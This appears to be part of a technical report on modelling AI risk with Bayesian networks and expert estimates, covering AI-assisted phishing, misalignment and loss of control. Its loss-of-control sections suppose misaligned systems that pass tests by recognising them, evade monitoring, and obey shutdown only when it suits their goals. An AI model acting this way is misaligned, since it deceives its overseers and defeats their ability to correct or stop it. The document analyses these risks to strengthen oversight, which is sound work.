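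Experiments on questions with known answers support splitting an estimate into parts in some cases but not others. In a 1994 study by MacGregor and Armstrong, 280 people made 1,078 estimates, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Multiplying parts was more accurate for extreme and very uncertain quantities, but often less accurate for others. This result favours splitting total damage into the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, which may each be uncertain by a factor of ten. It gives less reason to split a moderate probability, such as a 60% chance of initial access.

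A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein supports the critic. They showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Those who saw the full tree gave 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree with several major branches missing, so their figure for "other" should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experts who work through a modeller's list of attack steps may likewise forget what is not on it, and their estimate of a leak probability could be several times too low.

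Asking experts directly has produced useful estimates of biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey also estimated how the risk of an outbreak would change if a future trial showed that language models made novices five times as likely to complete the laboratory tasks. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a single chain of steps, making one step five times as likely would make the outcome five times as likely. The smaller increase makes sense because outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents and from skilled people who don't need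 the help. A causal model would reproduce it if novices accounted for a third of the original risk and other routes for the rest. Direct estimates of the total risk therefore help in choosing the model's structure, even though they varied by a factor of 200 among respondents.

Krys concedes nobody at SaferAI has yet compared the two approaches, and hopes to use direct estimates of the total to find where the detailed models are unrealistic. For the ransomware model, asking for the total at each of the five capability levels would add only five questions to the existing 50. These questions are best asked before the experts see the list of steps, so the list doesn't limit what they consider.

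## Matching methods to misuse, misalignment and loss-of-control models

Different parts of an AI risk model need different methods, because each method's main assumption fails in a different part. Attackers who misuse AI work through a series of steps, some with known success rates. A misaligned goal is hidden, and researchers disagree about its causes and consequences. Loss of control usually requires several conditions at once, including the failure of safeguards that share weaknesses.

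### Misuse: steps, routes and stale base rates

In their white paper, Jackson and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network for phishing. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which depends on attacker factors, such as the AI's command of language, and on defences, such as email filters. They present the network only as an illustration, but suggest evidence for each part: capability tests for the quality of the messages, black-market prices for the spread of automated tools, and historical counts for the number of attacks.

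Some of this evidence already exists. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails from an AI system that had researched its targets by itself. The rate was about the same for emails from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones.

An event chain fits phishing because an email has to get past the filter and then persuade its reader. If both rates held in an ordinary office, 2.75% of the AI's emails would get past the filter and 54% of those would get a click, or about 1.5% overall. That is far below the 12% for ordinary phishing without such a filter, so a model that covers only the attackers' side could get even the direction of the change wrong.

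The chain needs the click rate among emails that get past the filter, which may be higher than 54% because a natural-sounding email is probably more likely both to pass the filter and to get a click. Even if every email that got through were clicked, the total would be 2.75%, so the error here is less than a factor of two. Making message quality a parent of both steps would correct the error.

Noisy-OR is the natural choice for alternative routes of attack, such as email, text message and phone. It assumes that the routes don't help each other, but Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to combine them. An employee might get a fake text from the bank, then a fake email from the chief executive that mentions the text, then a call asking them to confirm their identity. If each message alone works 5% of the time, noisy-OR gives 14% for all three, but an expert might well say 30%, so the modeller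 should ask about the combination directly.

Base rates also go out of date. In a 2022 study, AI matched human experts, at a 30% click rate, only under the most optimistic assumptions about capabilities. Reported phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but this period starts well before chatbots became popular, so the rise doesn't measure AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

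They suggest that the risk threshold variable could have levels from "low" to "intolerable". A ranked node would be a poor way to calculate it, because the probability of the top level would depend mainly on the chosen standard deviation. Calculating a quantity such as successful attacks per year and setting the limit on that is safer.

### Misalignment: hidden variables and rival graphs

Modelers of misalignment first have to choose between rival accounts of how it would happen. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) combined several in one model. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, it used Carlsmith's premises as an "inside view", which is an estimate built from a causal account. The MTAIR diagram also contains "outside view" estimates, which start from more general prior considerations, and a part that weights the two. In the simplest case,

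$$P = w\,P_{\text{inside}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{outside}}.$$

If the inside view gives an invented estimate of 5% and the outside view gives 20%, a weight of 0.6 on the inside view produces a combined estimate of 11%. Raising that weight to 0.8 lowers the combined estimate to 8%, so the weight can affect the result as much as any premise.

Averaging takes only one extra number for each extra graph and avoids forcing incompatible theories into the same table. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, as Jackson and colleagues describe in their workshop report, but there is no such record for misalignment. The average also omits any route to catastrophe that is missing from all the graphs.

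People can get different graphs from the same text. The thesis chapter's version of Carlsmith's argument has different premises and probabilities from Carlsmith's report. The chapter's six probabilities multiply to 6.4%, but it gives a total of 5%.

In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, uses a network rather than a single chain. It has 11 true/false variables and estimates the chance that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe requires that somebody builds the AGI, and that it has a misaligned goal, can get around human control and has enough power, so only 2 of the 32 rows in the final probability table are above zero. With similar logic applied elsewhere, the whole network needs 30 parameters instead of 73.

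Pilditch could have cut more numbers from the 16-row table for whether people want to build and deploy the AGI. If people can't see the AGI's dangerous features, the probability is 80% whatever those features are. If they can see that it is misaligned and uncontrollable, the probability is 1% however powerful it is. A tree that uses one number for each of these two cases needs 8 numbers in all, which brings the total down to 22.

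The simulation gives a 1.68% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and the central values alone give about 1.6%. Both estimates assume that visible danger reduces developers' desire to build and deploy. Competing developers might go ahead anyway, and if that desire stayed at 80% regardless of danger, the central estimate would be 2.9%. This disagreement about the model's structure changes the estimate by almost a factor of two.

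All four requirements also depend on whether anyone has a workable AGI design. Pilditch's central values for 2070 give a 2.7% chance that all four hold, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.8%, because that treats them as independent. A chain in which every step is conditional on the earlier ones would avoid this error too.

Several of the variables treated as true or false are matters of degree, such as how well people understand the AGI and how vulnerable the surrounding systems are. Ranked nodes suit these variables, provided that experts also judge the worst levels directly.

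The goal is harder to estimate, because developers can only infer it from tests. Suppose one system in ten is misaligned, and a test passes 30% of misaligned systems and 95% of the others. If the tests' errors are independent, a system that passes three tests has a 0.35% chance of being misaligned. Suppose instead that a fifth of misaligned systems recognise tests and pass them all, while the overall pass rate for misaligned systems stays at 30%. The chance that a system passing all three is misaligned is then 2.5%, about seven times as high. "Recognises tests" should therefore be a parent of every test result.

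### Loss of control: conditions that have to meet

Modellers measure uplift by comparing attacks with and without AI. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so they have to estimate the total risk, or compare one AI system or set of safeguards with another.

There is also no standard list of steps like the catalogue of attack tactics. Studies based on systems theory offer a substitute. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. The analyst looks for commands that are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and then for their causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, apply this to people overseeing a process that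 contains an AI system. They find candidate causes in different parts of the loop:

- Rules: safety limits are missing because AI develops faster than regulation, or become inadequate as the system changes.
- Understanding: the AI system knows more and reasons more broadly than the people overseeing it.
- Commands: a system with its own goals obeys a shutdown order only when this doesn't interfere with them.
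- Timing: the AI system acts faster than people can respond.

In the loss-of-control model, gaps in understanding could be a parent of failed monitoring, and differences in speed could be a parent of late shutdown. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that change their own training, so a model that covers those needs more factors.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstruct from public documents. They doubt that probabilistic models are ready for this problem, because catastrophic loss of control has never happened and tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are immature. Fault trees are also used to find broken parts, but control can weaken while every part works as designed.

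The first two objections make any estimate uncertain. The last one applies less to Bayesian networks, because a variable doesn't have to represent a breakdown. For example, the monitoring system in the study reviews a session only after it ends, so its warning may come after the company has accepted the code. A network can include "warning comes after acceptance" as a variable even though nothing has broken.

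Their most useful finding for a causal model is that several controls share a common parent. One policy function sets the coding standards, the agent's restrictions, the requirements for code review and the thresholds for alerts. Pressure to work faster can gradually loosen all four. Suppose this has happened at one company in five, and each control there fails 30% of the time instead of 5%. Each control then fails 10% of the time on average across companies. If failures are otherwise independent, all four fail together in 0.16% of cases, 16 times as often as full independence would imply. A new AI model can have a similar effect immediately if the company calibrated its monitoring to the old one.

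These candidate causes are plausible but unmeasured. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of them, and they say that confirming any would take a company's internal data.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, describe loss of control in a way that suits noisy gates. In their account, society first becomes vulnerable by giving AI systems enough access and authority in important settings, and then misalignment or a malfunction triggers the loss of control. A DeMorgan gate can combine these triggers with access and safeguards. Stix and colleagues also split access into the resources available to a system and its permission to use them, and an operator can change each separately.

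Outcomes can have three degrees of severity: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, serious but containable events, and permanent catastrophe. A yes/no variable for whether an incident occurs combines all three, so each degree a decision depends on needs its own probability. Noisy-MAX would be risky here because it can't represent small failures that combine into a large one.

### Methods and likely errors

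For each part of a model, the table lists the method that fits it and what happens to the estimate if the least plausible assumption is false.

| Pathway | Part of the model | Method | Assumption most likely to be false | Estimate if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Ordered attack steps | Event chain | Average success rates also hold after earlier successes | Too low |
| Misuse | Alternative routes | Noisy-OR | Routes don't reinforce each other | Too low |
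| Misuse | Attacker skill, AI capability | Common parent | The parent explains all the dependence | Too low for chains, too high for alternative routes |
| Misalignment | Hidden goal and its tests | Common parent | Tests err independently | Too low after passed tests |
| Misalignment | Opacity, vulnerability | Ranked node | A spread that fits the middle levels also fits the worst one | Either |
| Misalignment | Disputed structure | Weighted average of graphs | The graphs include every important route | Too low |
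| Loss of control | Conditions needed together | Multiplying form | A safeguard works equally well on every system | Too low for capable systems if experts pictured weak ones, and too high in the reverse case |
| Loss of control | Safeguards with unknown shared weaknesses | Beta factor | A shared cause disables every safeguard | Too high |
| Loss of control | Unlisted triggers | Leak probability | The leak is negligible | Too low |

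Most of these errors make the estimate too low. A modeller who cannot check the assumptions should therefore not present the result as a cautious upper limit.

### A hybrid model of loss of control

The running example can combine two of these methods. Grouping the goal with capability, and monitoring with shutdown, reduced the 48 parameters to 18. Eight of those belong to the final table, whose parents are a dangerous attempt, a control failure and broad access. An incident mostly needs all three together, so the multiplying form can replace the eight numbers with four, for a total of 14. All the values here are invented:

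| Table | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempt | Misaligned goal, with high / medium / low capability | 50% / 20% / 2% |
| Dangerous attempt | No misaligned goal, with high / medium / low capability | 2% / 1% / 0.2% |
| Control failure | Monitoring fails and shutdown is late | 90% |
| Control failure | Only monitoring fails | 20% |
| Control failure | Only shutdown is late | 10% |
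| Control failure | Neither | 1% |
| Incident | Top value: attempt, control failure and broad access | 50% |
| Incident | Multiplier if there is no attempt | 0.01 |
| Incident | Multiplier if control holds | 0.02 |
| Incident | Multiplier if access is narrow | 0.2 |

As before, each yes/no cause is present in one deployment in ten, and 20% of systems are highly capable. Another 30% have medium capability and 50% have low capability. If the causes are independent, a dangerous attempt has a probability of 2.42% and a control failure 4.41%. The overall risk is the top value times the average multiplier for each parent:

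- attempt: 0.0242 + 0.9758 × 0.01 = 0.034
- control: 0.0441 + 0.9559 × 0.02 = 0.063
- access: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The product, 0.5 × 0.034 × 0.063 × 0.28, is about 0.0003, or three incidents per 10,000 deployments.

Now suppose a tenth of the failures of monitoring and shutdown have a shared cause. By the beta-factor formula, the chance that both fail rises from 0.010 to 0.018, although each still fails one time in ten. The table compares the effect of this change with that of three others:

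| Version | Incidents per 10,000 deployments | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 3.0 | |
| A tenth of oversight failures shared | 3.2 | +8% |
| Half of oversight failures shared | 4.2 | +40% |
| Monitoring fails half the time for misaligned, highly capable systems | 4.4 | +46% |
| Noisy-OR in the final table | 1.2 | −60% |

The noisy-OR uses the same probabilities as the hybrid for rows with no cause or one cause. The choice of gate has the largest effect, but most of that effect does not show in the overall rate. With all five original causes at their worst, the hybrid gives a 23% risk and the noisy-OR gives 0.2%.

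When the two safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the rate of control failures rises only slightly, because one failed safeguard can often cause a loss of control by itself. Only about a fifth of control failures in the example involve the failure of both. If operators lost control only when both safeguards failed, the same change would raise the rate from 1.4 to 1.8 incidents per 10,000, an increase of more than a quarter.

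Evasion deserves more attention here than the shared tenth. Modeling it takes only one extra number, the rate at which monitoring fails for misaligned, highly capable systems. Grouping the causes had removed this connection between the AI system and its oversight.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

A modeller can start by asking experts about a few rows that played no part in building the model. These held-out rows should include some dangerous combinations and some common ones, and experts should answer before they see the calculated values. For a misaligned, highly capable system with broad access, working monitoring and a late shutdown, the hybrid gives 3.0%. If experts say 10%, they probably think such a system can evade monitoring. This check shows whether the model matches the experts' beliefs, which may be wrong.

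Experiments on AI agents can test whether a causal model's structure matches how the agents behave. Ying and colleagues varied three conditions in every combination, and a developer could do the same with monitoring and capability. Suppose the developer runs each of the four combinations 200 times, and monitoring cuts unauthorised actions from 40 to 8 for a weaker agent but only from 80 to 60 for a stronger one. The multiplying form fails this test because it requires monitoring to reduce unauthorised actions by the same ratio for both agents. Such tests cover only mild incidents, and an agent that recognises the experiment may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

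Fitting two methods to the same answers takes no further expert time. In the example, halving the share of misaligned goals, monitoring failures or broad access lowers the risk by 24%, 19% and 14% respectively with the multiplying form, and by 13%, 10% and 3% with noisy-OR. The two versions rank the measures in the same order but disagree about the size of the risk. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than exact totals. The agreement is weaker evidence if both versions share a mistake, such as a missing arrow.

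Analysts can also check parts of a model against records. In their white paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a model predicts new incidents from earlier data. A phishing model could use data up to 2023 to predict click rates and attack counts in later years. The modeller should finalise the graph and the numbers before looking at the new incidents, because it is easy to build a model that "predicts" a known attack. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and that attacks made without AI are becoming harder to find, so the baseline gets less reliable over time.

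For loss of control, a company can check the oversight tables without waiting for an incident. It can run shutdown drills, and it can plant violations to see how often monitoring misses them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. If these get worse together, the company has evidence of a shared cause and should stop using the old failure rates.

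### What a graph without loops leaves out

Attackers and defenders respond to each other, which a graph without loops can't show directly. Suppose a filter that blocks 90% of 1,000 phishing emails improves to 95%. A static model predicts that the number getting through will fall from 100 to 50. If attackers respond by sending 1,500 emails, 75 get through, which is only half the predicted reduction.

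Feedback can also weaken oversight without an opponent. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's code enters the company's codebase, which the agent then uses as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgments, including its mistakes. Suppose the tests catch 90% of a certain kind of flaw at first, and that rate falls by 5% of its current value each month. After a year the tests catch 49%, so the share they miss has grown from 10% to 51%, but a static model would still use 10%.

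A dynamic Bayesian network removes the loop by having this month's defences affect next month's attacks, but it requires more questions for experts. If attack intensity and defence strength each have three levels, a static model with one arrow between them needs 8 parameters. If each depends on both variables in the previous month, the transition tables need another 36. Treating the variables as ranked nodes would cut the 36 to about six, namely two weights and a variance for each table.

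Pilditch's simulation covers many years but doesn't solve this problem, because it recalculates the network each year with new inputs and carries nothing over. For example, a narrowly avoided disaster in 2050 would not make anyone more careful in 2051. Pilditch suggests adding such effects with a dynamic Bayesian network.

The workshop participants also considered agent-based models, which simulate attackers and defenders individually, and static models that analysts replace often. They doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep its models up to date. Replacing static models often works only if feedback is slow compared with the time between updates. A yearly update may be enough to capture the effects of new regulation, but an attacker can change tactics within hours, so a model of a single attack has to include the defenders' response from the start.
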